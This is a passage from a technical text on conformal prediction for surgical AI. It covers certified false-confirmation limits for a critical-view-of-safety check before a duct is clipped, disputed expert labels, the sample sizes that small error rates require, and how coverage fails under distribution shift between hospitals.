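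More calibration patients would allow narrower intervals. In simulations with an 80% target, Lee and colleagues found that their method covered 85.5% of new cases with ten calibration groups and 81.3% with 50. For the 85% direction target, 60 calibration patients would lower the share of calibration errors that the interval must cover from 99.2% to 86.4%. But Sangalli and colleagues had fewer than 60 patients even for training the forecasting network.

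The guarantee also assumes that the order of sequences within each patient doesn't matter. Surgical video has a definite order, from the approach to the removal of the tumour, so the assumption is reasonable only for a moment chosen at random from the new operation. Coverage could be much lower during the few minutes when the instrument is next to an artery.

Early observations from the new patient might help, since the system learns the true movement eight frames after each forecast. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses some observations from a new group, here the patient, to adapt the score and the others for calibration. This requires removing one randomly chosen calibration group and assigning its size to the new one. With only six patients, that is a considerable loss. The weight on the infinite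 score would fall below its original level only after more than a quarter of the operation, although the adapted score might narrow the intervals sooner. The proof also assumes that observations within a group are independent draws from one distribution, which consecutive movements are not.

A team that can't set aside patients for calibration could use the jackknife+, which Lee and colleagues adapt to grouped data. Their method retrains the model with each group left out in turn and measures the errors on that group. All 67 patients outside the detector's training set could then be used for both training and calibration. The forecasting network is simple enough that retraining it 67 times, once per patient, seems feasible. The guaranteed coverage would be only 1 − 2α, though the jackknife+ usually comes close to 1 − α in practice.

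## Controlling false confirmations before a duct is clipped

Clipping the wrong duct takes a moment and can cause lasting harm. The main safeguard in gallbladder removal is the critical view of safety, which Strasberg and colleagues introduced in 1995. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon should see that the anatomy meets three criteria:

- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
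- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the tissue that attaches it to the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder. These are the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

The last criterion bears most directly on the illusion behind most bile duct injuries, because the common bile duct doesn't enter the gallbladder.

Networks are still unreliable at identifying this anatomy. In *CasCVS-Net*, Toh, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network that outlines the structures and then judges the criteria from its own outlines. It recognized the criteria better than two earlier systems on a public dataset, but its outlines of the cystic plate and the hepatocystic triangle overlapped the correct ones by an average of only 15% (shared area divided by combined area).

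An automatic check can fail to confirm an adequate view, in which case the surgeon has to look again. It can also confirm an inadequate view, which reinforces the mistake it was meant to catch. This second error, a false confirmation, is the one to limit. A check that never confirms any view makes no false confirmations, so any limit on them has to be considered together with the share of adequate views the check confirms.

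Xiang and colleagues built a check that covers the last 90 seconds before the first clip. Once a second, a network estimates the probability that each of three criteria is met, and the program multiplies these probabilities into one score. To ignore brief spikes, it takes the lowest score of the last three seconds and confirms the view when this value reaches a threshold τ. The highest such value in a video therefore determines whether the program ever confirms the view.

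Each calibration case is therefore a whole operation, so thousands of frames from six patients aren't counted as thousands of cases. A limit on false confirmations also already accounts for the check running once a second. The limit wouldn't hold for a longer window, because that would give the score more chances to cross the threshold.

The videos come from a challenge run by SAGES, a US society of endoscopic surgeons, and cover 54 institutions in 24 countries. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video. A video counts as sufficient if a majority of its raters marked each criterion as met. Of the 700 development videos, 205 were sufficient and 495 insufficient. In 135 of the insufficient videos, a single rater marked all three criteria as met. Xiang and colleagues call these 135 videos disputed and the other 360 insufficient videos clear.

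### Limiting an average loss

Ordinary conformal prediction can already limit false confirmations on average. The team computes a threshold from only the insufficient videos, as with the separate p-values for ambiguous instructions. With 495 videos and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 447th smallest value, and 48 of the 495 values exceed it.

That approach treats an error as all or nothing, which suits a confirmation but not every surgical output. If a network outlines the cystic duct, it can miss a tenth of the duct or all of it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Here the loss L could be the share of the duct's pixels that the outline omits, and a higher caution setting λ would draw a larger outline. If B is the largest possible loss, the procedure chooses the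 smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The proof resembles the rank argument:

1. Imagine knowing the new case's loss too, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α.
2. The formula puts B, the worst possible value, in place of the unknown loss. The chosen λ is therefore at least as cautious as λ′.
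3. Since more caution never raises the loss, the new case's loss at λ is no higher than at λ′.
4. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is their average, which is at most α.

If the loss is one for a missed answer and zero otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the formula allows one miss because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before.

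Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the expected loss, defined as the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. For a duct, an expected loss of 10% could mean that every outline omits a tenth of the duct, which may be harmless, or that one outline in ten omits the whole duct. If only large omissions matter, the team should define the loss to count only those.

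The guarantee depends on the requirement that more caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses without this property for which the procedure's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit is chosen. The share of confirmations that are wrong does not have this property either, because raising τ removes both right and wrong confirmations, and the share can rise if more right ones than wrong ones disappear.

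When the loss does not always fall as the system becomes more cautious, one way to restore the guarantee is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the system far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with applying the same correction to the average loss, which gives a lower curve but omits the finite-sample adjustment. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs only a kind of stability, which roughly means that adding one calibration case has little effect on how the chosen setting performs. A loss that falls with caution is one way to get that stability, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

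### The binomial test and the threshold scan

Conformal risk control limits an average over calibration sets, and a hospital that calibrates once may be unlucky, as the beta distribution of realized coverage showed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a different guarantee. If R(τ) is the true error rate at threshold τ, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(R(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

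The confidence parameter δ is the accepted probability that the calibration set leads to a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit α. For each candidate threshold, the method tries to reject the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. It works for any error rate that a team can test, including one that doesn't fall steadily as the threshold becomes more cautious. However, it requires independent draws from one population, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

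Xiang and colleagues apply it as follows, with α and δ both 0.1:

1. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. At each one, count the false confirmations N among the n calibration videos of a group, such as the disputed ones.
3. Compute the probability that a check with a true error rate of exactly α would make N or fewer errors in n videos: p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ N). A small p-value means that so few errors would be surprising if the limit were broken.
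4. Do the same for every group with a limit of its own, and keep the largest p-value.
5. If it is at most δ, the threshold passes and the scan moves on. At the first failure, the scan stops and the team uses the last threshold that passed.

The team takes the largest p-value because one broken limit is enough to make a threshold unacceptable. For the 135 disputed videos, the binomial formula gives these results near the boundary:

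| Disputed videos confirmed | Share of 135 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.2% | 0.034 | passes |
| 8 | 5.9% | 0.069 | passes |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.122 | fails |

To certify a limit of 10%, the check can confirm at most eight disputed calibration videos, or 5.9%. The difference allows for chance variation in the calibration sample. This margin is smaller in larger groups. Among all 495 insufficient videos, the test allows 40 false confirmations (8.1%), not many fewer than the 48 that ordinary calibration allows.

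Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes, but scanning them in a fixed order avoids this. To accept any threshold whose true error rate is above α, the scan must first pass the earliest such threshold in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. In the earlier example of a robot with 20 candidate thresholds, dividing δ among them raised the minimum number of operations for a 5% limit from 45 to 104. Each threshold also required new operations. A passive check doesn't alter the video, so the team can reuse the same calibration videos for every candidate.

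Xiang and colleagues set limits on false confirmations for all insufficient videos, for the disputed ones, and for six groups by equipment vendor or country. They also limit premature confirmations, in which the check confirms a sufficient video before a majority of the raters could see every criterion. They added this limit after a recognizer trained on labels for whole videos learned to anticipate and confirmed 18% of sufficient videos too early, compared with 8% for the recognizer it was meant to improve.

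The certified rule uses the same threshold for every patient. Disputed labels matter only during calibration, so applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether a panel will later disagree about the video, which nobody in the operating room could know.

### Results on 300 test videos

Before downloading the test labels, Xiang and colleagues fixed the protocol, models and thresholds and recorded digital fingerprints of 34 files. No outside party timestamped the record, but this is still more discipline than most work in this field shows. They then ran the main recognizer once on 300 test videos, of which 62 were sufficient, 39 disputed and 199 clear:

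| Outcome | Standard conformal calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmations, all insufficient videos | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| False confirmations, disputed videos | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| False confirmations, clear videos | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| False share of all confirmations | 25 of 54 (46%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

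Standard calibration came close to its 10% target overall, but it wrongly confirmed eight of the disputed videos, or a fifth of them. Five of the eight did not meet the criterion of two and only two structures, and in the other three the triangle was not cleared.

The certified rule made far fewer false confirmations, but a surgeon can hardly trust each confirmation more, because nearly half were wrong under either rule. Both rules limit the share of insufficient videos that the check confirms, not the share of confirmations that are wrong. Insufficient videos made up 79% of the test set, so even a small error rate among them produced about as many false confirmations as there were correct ones. A confirmation raised the chance of an adequate view from 21% to 53%, which is informative but not enough to justify clipping a duct. Xiang and colleagues also tried to limit the share of confirmations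 that are wrong, but on the development data they could not certify any threshold, even at a limit of 30%.

Most of the lost sensitivity comes from the limit for disputed videos. In the development data, a rule that certified only the overall error rate confirmed 33% of sufficient videos on time, and adding the disputed limit cut this to 11%. High confidence alone doesn't protect the disputed group, since the check still confirmed 18% of disputed videos when only the overall rate was certified. Conformal risk control with a loss that counted disputed errors 5 or 11 times as heavily left that figure at 16% to 19%, because it still limits only a weighted average across all videos.

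An intermediate option is to compute an ordinary conformal threshold for each group and use the strictest. Like the certified rule, this confirmed only two of 39 disputed cases in the test videos, but it confirmed 11 of 62 sufficient ones on time instead of six. Its limits hold only on average over calibration sets. When Xiang and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 resampled versions of the development data, it broke at least one limit 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule. A hospital might reasonably accept this weaker assurance for a purely advisory check.

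The evidence for this is thin, despite the careful protocol. Eight errors in 39 exceed the 10% target with a one-sided p-value of 0.037, but that calculation assumes the videos are independent, and videos from one hospital share surgeons and equipment. When Xiang and colleagues resampled whole countries, the interval for the standard rule's disputed error rate ran from 7% to 33%, which includes the target.

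The test is even less conclusive about the certified rule. Two errors in 39 are compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and a rule with a true rate of exactly 10% would make two or fewer errors about 24% of the time. The certified rule wrongly confirmed five of 36 (14%) among videos from one vendor. That could be chance, but it doesn't show that the limit holds for that vendor's videos.

The test videos also differed from the development videos. The sufficient share fell from 29% to 21%, and the disputed share of insufficient videos fell from 27% to 16%. The team had expected 58 disputed test videos and got 39, which weakened its main comparison. Under standard calibration, the error rate stayed at about 21% among disputed videos but rose from 6% to 8.5% among clear ones, which may be chance. Without that rise, the smaller share of disputed videos would have lowered the overall rate to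 about 8%, but it ended up near 10%.

For these reasons the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the system as tested, and Xiang and colleagues say so. Their calibration scores also came from five versions of the network, each applied to videos it had not trained on, a common approximation. As a check, they calibrated each version separately on videos it had never seen, and the disputed errors on the test set were again eight and two. They also left each of 21 vendor and country groups out of calibration in turn. In the left-out groups, the certified rule confirmed about 5% of disputed cases and the standard rule about 21%.

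### Why a better recognizer can confirm more disputed videos

One might expect the excess of disputed errors to disappear as recognizers improve. Xiang and colleagues prove the opposite for an idealized panel. Suppose each video has a fixed number of experts in the pool of 20 who would approve it, and three experts drawn at random decide its label by majority. Counting the possible panels gives:

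| Experts who would approve, of 20 | Chance that the panel approves | Chance of one approving vote if the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 27% |
| 8 | 34% | 71% |
| 14 | 80% | 91% |

Both probabilities rise together. Suppose a perfect recognizer knows how many experts would approve each video. To confirm as many sufficient videos as possible while confirming 10% of the insufficient ones, it should start with the videos that the most experts approve and work downwards, because this order yields the largest number of sufficient videos per error. But the insufficient videos near the top are almost all disputed, so the errors fall mostly on disputed videos. Among all rules with the same average error rate, this one confirms the largest number of sufficient videos and also the largest number of disputed ones.

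A poor recognizer spreads its errors more evenly, because it sometimes gives a high score to a video that no expert would approve. If the overall error rate is fixed, making fewer of these errors allows more errors on disputed videos. For example, if 27% of insufficient videos are disputed and the overall rate is 10%, lowering the rate among clear videos from 6% to 3% allows the rate among disputed ones to rise from 21% to 29%. A perfect recognizer would confirm between 17% and 31% of disputed videos under any distribution of expert opinion that exactly reproduces the development votes.

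The proof depends on several assumptions that hold only roughly:

- An automated system assigned the raters, and the challenge's organizers don't describe the assignment as random.
- The challenge takes a majority on each criterion separately, so a video can be sufficient even if only one rater marked all three. This happened in 11 development videos and seven test videos.
- The result about improving accuracy compares recognizers that are noisier or less noisy versions of the same ideal. Two networks with different designs need not be related in that way.

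The excess of errors among disputed videos is fairly well supported, but the claim that it grows with accuracy has only weak support in the data and remains mostly theoretical. Across 11 recognizers on the development videos, higher accuracy went with more disputed errors (rank correlation 0.89), but the recognizers shared the same videos and the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.92. The order reversed on the test set, where a second recognizer that also used information from earlier frames was less accurate than the main one, yet with standard calibration confirmed 12 of the 39 disputed videos, compared with eight for the main one. A repeat on another dataset had only 20 disputed cases, and 18 of them came from one lenient rater.

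The theory also predicts that, once the disputed group has its own limit, less noisy recognition will let the check confirm more sufficient videos, because it can no longer concentrate its errors on disputed ones. In a model fitted to the votes, a perfect recognizer could confirm about two-thirds of sufficient videos under the 10% limit for disputed videos. Three votes per video are too few to determine the true maximum, which could be anywhere from 39% to 81% for the test set.

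### When the correct answer is a vote

No dataset on the critical view of safety records bile duct injuries, so a confirmation counts as false if a panel of three experts wouldn't have given it. Under this definition, even a perfect recognizer can be marked wrong. If it confirms a video that 14 of 20 experts approve, the confirmation still counts as false when two of the other six are on the panel.

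Xiang and colleagues estimate how often that happens. In their fitted model, with a recognizer about as accurate as theirs, 56% of the disputed videos that standard calibration confirms would also fail a vote of the whole pool. With a perfect recognizer, 23% would. At today's accuracy, somewhat more than half of these confirmations are therefore probably real errors. As recognition improves, a growing share of the remaining ones would be cases where the panel disagreed with the wider pool. These figures depend on the model. Without it, the share of disputed videos that most experts would reject could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

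They answer that a check shouldn't override a large minority of experts in either case. That is defensible for a tool meant to catch overconfidence, but how much agreement to require is a clinical judgement that can't be derived from calibration.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for prediction sets. Suppose 60% of experts would label an endoscope frame "dissection" and 40% "clipping". A large panel would always vote for dissection, so a set containing only dissection would always cover the voted label but miss the answer 40% of experts would give. In a study of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed, Stutz and colleagues calibrated sets to cover the voted label 72% of the time. When they measured coverage of the experts' own opinions instead, the sets fell short of that target by 10% on average.

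Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, preserves the experts' disagreement by drawing several labels for each calibration image at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions, and calibrating on all of them. Labels that share an image aren't exchangeable with a single label from a new one, for the same reason that thousands of frames from one patient are not independent cases. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that Stutz and colleagues therefore average p-values and obtain a guarantee of 1 − 2α, as with the repeated sampling of patients. It proposes using e-values instead. These are non-negative measures of evidence with an expected value of at most one when the hypothesis is true. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other.

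Calibrating on the spread of raters' opinions wouldn't solve the problem with disputed confirmations. Suppose the check confirms whenever its prediction set contains only "sufficient". If all three raters judged the video insufficient, the set misses all three verdicts. If only two did, it misses two, and the method counts the confirmation as two-thirds of an error. It therefore penalises false confirmations less in the disputed cases that Xiang and colleagues want to protect. Its guarantee also holds only on average over videos. The approach is better suited to displaying plausible diagnoses than to a check that can support a decision to clip.

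Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage of the true condition if the data contain only opinions about it. A system can at best be calibrated to what experts would have said.

### How many cases a small error rate needs

An error rate of 10% is lax for a check before clipping. The binomial test shows what a stricter limit would take. As in the earlier calculation that gave a minimum of 22 cases, the most favourable result is no error at all among a group's n calibration videos. Its p-value, (1 − α)^n, has to be at most δ:

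(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by log(1 − α) reverses the inequality. For small α, log(1 − α) is close to −α, and with δ = 0.1 the minimum is about 2.3/α. In the development data, 135 of 700 videos were disputed, so a team has to collect about five videos to obtain one disputed case:

| Limit α | Minimum for an average guarantee | Minimum for 90% confidence | Videos needed to find that many disputed cases |
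|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | about 110 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | about 230 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | about 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | about 12,000 |

Three experts would have to rate each of these videos. The SAGES data, with 135 disputed development videos, can support limits of 10% and 5% but not 1%. The other dataset has 20 disputed cases, too few to support even the 10% limit. A dataset that publishes only the consensus label can't support any limit for disputed videos.

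These minimums also apply only if calibration produces no false confirmations. A single one raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 230 cases to 388. A threshold strict enough to avoid all errors may confirm hardly any sufficient videos. Even at a 5% limit, the certified rule confirmed only 7% to 9% of them on time. Raising confidence by reducing δ from 10% to 1% doubles the number of cases required, while lowering the error limit α from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about ten.

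### False confirmations, injuries and robot failures

Bile duct injury occurs in roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of gallbladder removals, a range that Toh and colleagues take from a 2020 guideline. Comparing a false-confirmation limit with this range doesn't show that a limit of 10% is dangerous or that one of 0.1% is safe, because the two rates have different denominators and describe different events. The injury rate is the share of all operations in which a duct is damaged. The false-confirmation rate is the share of inadequate views that the check approves, and most inadequate views don't lead to an injury. In the SAGES videos, more than 70% of views were insufficient, while injuries affect fewer than 1% of patients.

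The effect of false confirmations on the injury rate depends on what proportion of them lead to an injury that the surgeon would otherwise have avoided. Nobody has measured this proportion, which would vary with how far surgeons rely on a confirmation. Suppose 80% of views are inadequate and the check confirms 10% of those, so 8% of all operations have a false confirmation. If one in 1,000 of these led to such an injury, the check would add eight injuries per 100,000 operations to the existing 300 to 700. If one in 20 did, it would add 400 and might double the injury rate. The false-confirmation rate also doesn't capture injuries that the check could prevent by withholding confirmation.

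Industrial robots face requirements that look far stricter still. Robots that work alongside people commonly have to meet performance level d, a category in an international safety standard that allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, show how a conformal error rate relates to such a figure. Their system predicts where a person's joints will be, surrounds each with a conformal region, and stops the robot if its path would enter one. They calculate

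dangerous failures per hour ≤ checks per hour × P(prediction fails) × P(dangerous contact, given a failed prediction)

The robot checks its path every four milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. The probability that at least one joint leaves its predicted region is at most 1.3% per check, so thousands of predictions could fail each hour. Very few of these failures would lead to dangerous contact, because the person is usually out of the robot's reach. When failed predictions were simulated at 265 billion placements around the robot, only four led to dangerous contact. Combining the check rate with these two probabilities gives a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous contacts per hour, just within the limit, with 99.999% confidence under the simulated conditions.

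The same machine can therefore have a conformal error rate of about 1% and a failure rate of one in a million hours. Thumm and colleagues could convert one rate into the other because they could simulate what follows a failed prediction. The conversion depends on their assumption that the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. They call the result necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also requires safeguards such as fault detection and protection against failures with a common cause. Their system has a single processing channel and no backup hardware.

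A check before clipping has no comparable simulation. It also involves one consequential decision per operation instead of thousands per hour. A false confirmation leads to an injury only if the surgeon acts on it, and a surgeon's response is harder to model than the position of a robot arm.

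## How coverage fails when operations differ from the calibration cases

A team that calibrates a system on last year's operations and uses it on next year's assumes that the two are exchangeable. This is doubtful in surgery, for many reasons. Hospitals buy new endoscopes, surgeons adopt new techniques, and a system from one centre spreads to others with different patients. Each change is a distribution shift, a difference between the population that supplied the calibration cases and the one in which the team uses the system. After a shift, the procedure still returns prediction sets that look no different from valid ones.

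### Where the rank argument breaks

The coverage guarantee follows from the assumption that the true answer's score in the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, meaning the n calibration scores and its own. Most differences between new operations and the calibration cases make this assumption false.

Sometimes only the images change, as when a hospital replaces its endoscope or when blood and smoke obscure the view more than they did in the calibration videos. The anatomy and the correct answers are the same as before, but the network recognizes the anatomy less well, so the correct answers tend to get higher scores. Those scores then exceed the threshold more often than the accepted 10% of the time.

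The mix of cases can also change while each type of case stays the same. A referral centre, which receives difficult cases from other hospitals, treats more inflamed gallbladders and unusual ducts than the hospital that supplied the calibration set. Within each type, every rank is still equally likely for a new case. But a new case is more likely than a calibration case to be of a hard type, so the ranks are no longer equally likely when all types are pooled.

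A change in the relation between image and answer is harder to notice. Suppose a panel of experts adopts a stricter standard for the critical view of safety. The videos and the network's outputs stay the same, but some views that used to count as sufficient are now insufficient. The true answers in those videos therefore get higher scores and ranks. Examining the images would not reveal this change. A new surgical technique can have a similar effect. For example, if surgeons start to free part of the gallbladder from the liver before they clip the duct, a frame that once belonged to a late phase may now belong to an early one.

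If the true answer is not among the candidates, the procedure never computes a score for it. The first step of the proof then fails, because it requires the set to contain the true answer whenever that answer's score is at most q. For example, a network that can output only four phases of gallbladder removal cannot identify a fifth, such as a pause to control bleeding, so coverage of those frames is zero even if the set contains all four phases. Adding a "none of these" option helps only if the calibration set includes cases in which that option is correct. If the network can output the true answer but no calibration case had it, the new case's score may not be equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. This was the problem with the Nagoya team's resolvable requests, which the calibration set did not include.

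The system can also cause a shift. In the calibration videos for a check before clipping, surgeons stopped dissecting when they judged the view adequate. Once the check is in use, some may keep dissecting until it confirms the view. An inadequate view then has many more chances to cross the threshold, and surgeons may learn which camera angle produces a confirmation. Feedback can also help if a missing confirmation prompts more careful dissection. Because the calibration cases set the threshold, and the threshold affects how surgeons operate, new operations differ from the calibration cases even if the patients, surgeons and equipment are the same. Recordings made before the system came into use don't show this effect.

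### A referral centre with more unusual anatomy

An invented example shows how much the case mix alone can matter. Suppose a system covers 91% of operations with ordinary anatomy and 41% of those with rare anatomy. It moves from the hospital where the team calibrated it to a referral centre:

| | First hospital | Referral centre |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rare anatomy | 2% | 20% |
| Coverage, ordinary anatomy | 91% | 91% |
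| Coverage, rare anatomy | 41% | 41% |
| Average coverage | 90% | 81% |
| Share of all misses that involve rare anatomy | 12% | 62% |

Average coverage is 0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 41% = 90% at the first hospital and 0.80 × 91% + 0.20 × 41% = 81% at the second. The system is unchanged and would give each patient the same set at either hospital. Its coverage of rare anatomy was already poor at the first hospital, but this would have been hard to detect there because a test on 100 operations would include only about two patients with rare anatomy and probably one miss among them.

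The same calculation applies when the groups are the answers themselves. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), on predicting deaths in hospital, defines coverage separately for survivors (C_0) and for patients who died (C_1). If μ is the mortality rate, overall coverage is

C = (1 − μ)·C_0 + μ·C_1

Unless C_0 and C_1 are equal, overall coverage changes with the hospital's mortality rate.

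Mehrtens and colleagues resampled real test images of tissue with and without tumour to change the proportions of the two classes. Coverage no longer met the target, even though the images came from the same hospitals as the calibration images. The researchers consider such a change easy to overlook because developers tend to look for changes in the images and forget about the labels.

### Small sets on unfamiliar tissue

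A robot that hands over when its prediction set is large may not be safe after a shift, because unfamiliar inputs don't always produce large sets. The set grows when the network spreads its probability over several answers, but an unfamiliar image can lead the network to put nearly all the probability on one answer, which keeps the set small.

A prediction set can shrink on unfamiliar images even with logistic regression, one of the simplest models for a yes-or-no question. The model adds up weighted measurements to get a number z and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose z is 1.5 for a familiar image, so "yes" has a probability of 0.82 and "no" has 0.18. If the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.10, it contains both. Now suppose a new light source makes the images brighter than any the model was trained on and doubles every measurement. Then z becomes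 3, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.95, and "no" falls to 0.05 and drops out of the set.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, reports an extreme coverage failure. With a 90% target, coverage was 97% on data like the calibration set but only 22% to 25% on patients from MIMIC, a database of US hospital records. Logistic regression produced prediction sets with a single answer for every MIMIC patient, and another simple model did so for 99%. About three-quarters of these answers were wrong. Random errors can't explain this, because guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. The models may have given nearly everyone the same answer in a population where it was usually wrong.

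Computing coverage requires the true diagnoses, so the operator can learn that coverage has fallen only after someone has established them. Until then, the operator sees single, confident answers. The study nevertheless presents the fall in coverage as an immediate signal to the operator that the model is outside its valid domain.

Prediction sets can also grow larger on unfamiliar cases, as they should. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson and colleagues tested a system for detecting prostate cancer on 179 biopsies with rare tissue types that it had seldom or never seen. At a confidence level of 99.9%, it returned both answers, benign and cancer, for 80% of these biopsies and 22% of ordinary ones. The system made 44 errors without the conformal step and three with it. This is a considerable benefit if a pathologist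 reviews every uncertain case.

Three errors in 179 biopsies is still an error rate of 1.7%, 17 times the accepted rate. All three were among the 36 biopsies for which the system gave a single answer, so 8% of those answers were wrong. Two of the errors involved Cowper's glands, normal structures that can look like cancer. The system returned no empty sets, although the paper describes an empty set as the typical sign of a case unlike the training data.

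The 99.9% level was also stricter than the calibration data could support. Olsson and colleagues calibrated the two classes separately, with 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. Under the rank argument, a system can exclude a class at that level only if it has at least 999 calibration cases in that class. They describe their p-value as a proportion of the calibration cases, without counting the new case, which would explain how the system could still exclude answers.

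The difference between the two studies probably depends on what the unfamiliar cases resemble. A benign growth that looks somewhat like cancer falls between the two classes and gets a large prediction set, whereas an input that looks like a clear example of the wrong class gets a small one. A common bile duct pulled out of line could easily look like a clear example of a cystic duct and get a small set.

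### A bound on the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage a shift can cost. Write Z for the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and Z^i for the same sequence with the new case and the i-th calibration case swapped. R(Z) is the list of the n + 1 scores. The bound uses the total-variation distance, d_TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if an observer could always tell them apart. For ordinary conformal prediction,

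coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σ_i d_TV(R(Z), R(Z^i))

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

The proof, which also appears in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, modifies the rank argument:

1. With no ties, the set misses the true answer exactly when the new score is among the n + 1 − k largest.
2. Swapping the new case with case i changes the probability of any event by at most the distance between the two lists of scores. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the probability that case i is among the largest, plus that distance.
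3. Average this over all n + 1 positions, counting the new case as swapped with itself at a distance of zero. Only n + 1 − k cases can be among the largest, which is at most a share α of them. The average distance is what remains.

The bound can be very loose. For independent cases, each distance in the sum is at most twice the total-variation distance between a calibration case and the new one. In the referral example, that total-variation distance is at most 0.18, the change in the share of rare anatomy between the two hospitals. The bound therefore allows coverage to fall by up to 36 percentage points, to 54%, but it fell by only nine.

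*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter version that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance compares the share of cases scoring below a given value in each population, and is the largest gap between the two shares at any value. At the threshold, the shares are 90% and 81%, so the distance is at least 9 percentage points. It can't exceed 18 percentage points, because only 18% of the cases have changed type.

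A surgical team cannot calculate either bound before an operation. Both depend on the distribution of the true answers' scores in the new patient's population. One patient is not enough to estimate that distribution, and computing even one of those scores requires the true answer, which the system is trying to predict. The team could compare old and new images without labels, but the resulting bound would often be useless. If a new endoscope gives every image a recognizable tint, the total-variation distance between old and new images is one, and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero, even though the scores may hardly have changed.

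With enough labelled operations from the new hospital, the team could estimate the distances, but it could also use those operations to recalibrate the system, which would make the bound unnecessary. Long and colleagues analyse methods that correct the threshold for a shift. These methods require a known limit on the size of the shift, which the team has to supply from its own judgement.

Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. Coverage falls if the answers become harder to predict than in the calibration cases, and rises if they become easier. Barber and colleagues add that no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to the earlier ones.

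### Measured losses

Evidence from surgical video is scarce. In the closest example, Xiang and colleagues found that error rates on disputed videos in the check for the critical view of safety hardly changed for vendors and countries left out of calibration. This is mildly reassuring about new equipment and new countries, but it concerns one decision in one operation and measures false confirmations, not the coverage of prediction sets. No published study appears to have calibrated a surgical system on one procedure and measured coverage on another.

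Sangalli and colleagues could measure coverage across hospitals by calibrating on some of their centres and testing on the rest. However, they reserved only ten patients for calibration and testing, which is too few to show much.

The most detailed measurements from the operating room concern anaesthesia. Jia (2026), in *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG*, calculated a lower limit for each patient's blood pressure over the next 30 seconds, with a target of at most 5% misses. In the main experiment, Jia calibrated on 315 patients during maintenance, the steady middle part of an anaesthetic, and tested on other patients at the same hospital in Seoul. Patients aged 65 or over whose pressure came from an arm cuff, instead of a sensor in an artery, had the most misses:

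| Situation | Misses, all patients | Misses, older patients with a cuff |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, as in calibration | – | 6.8% |
| Going to sleep and waking up | – | 9.9% |
| Whole operation | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Gas instead of intravenous anaesthetic, drug-pump inputs set to zero | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| Gas instead of intravenous anaesthetic, model without drug-pump inputs | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| Ward with 60% older patients with a cuff | 5.2% | 5.9% |

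(For the change of anaesthetic and the ward, the calibration data covered whole operations.)

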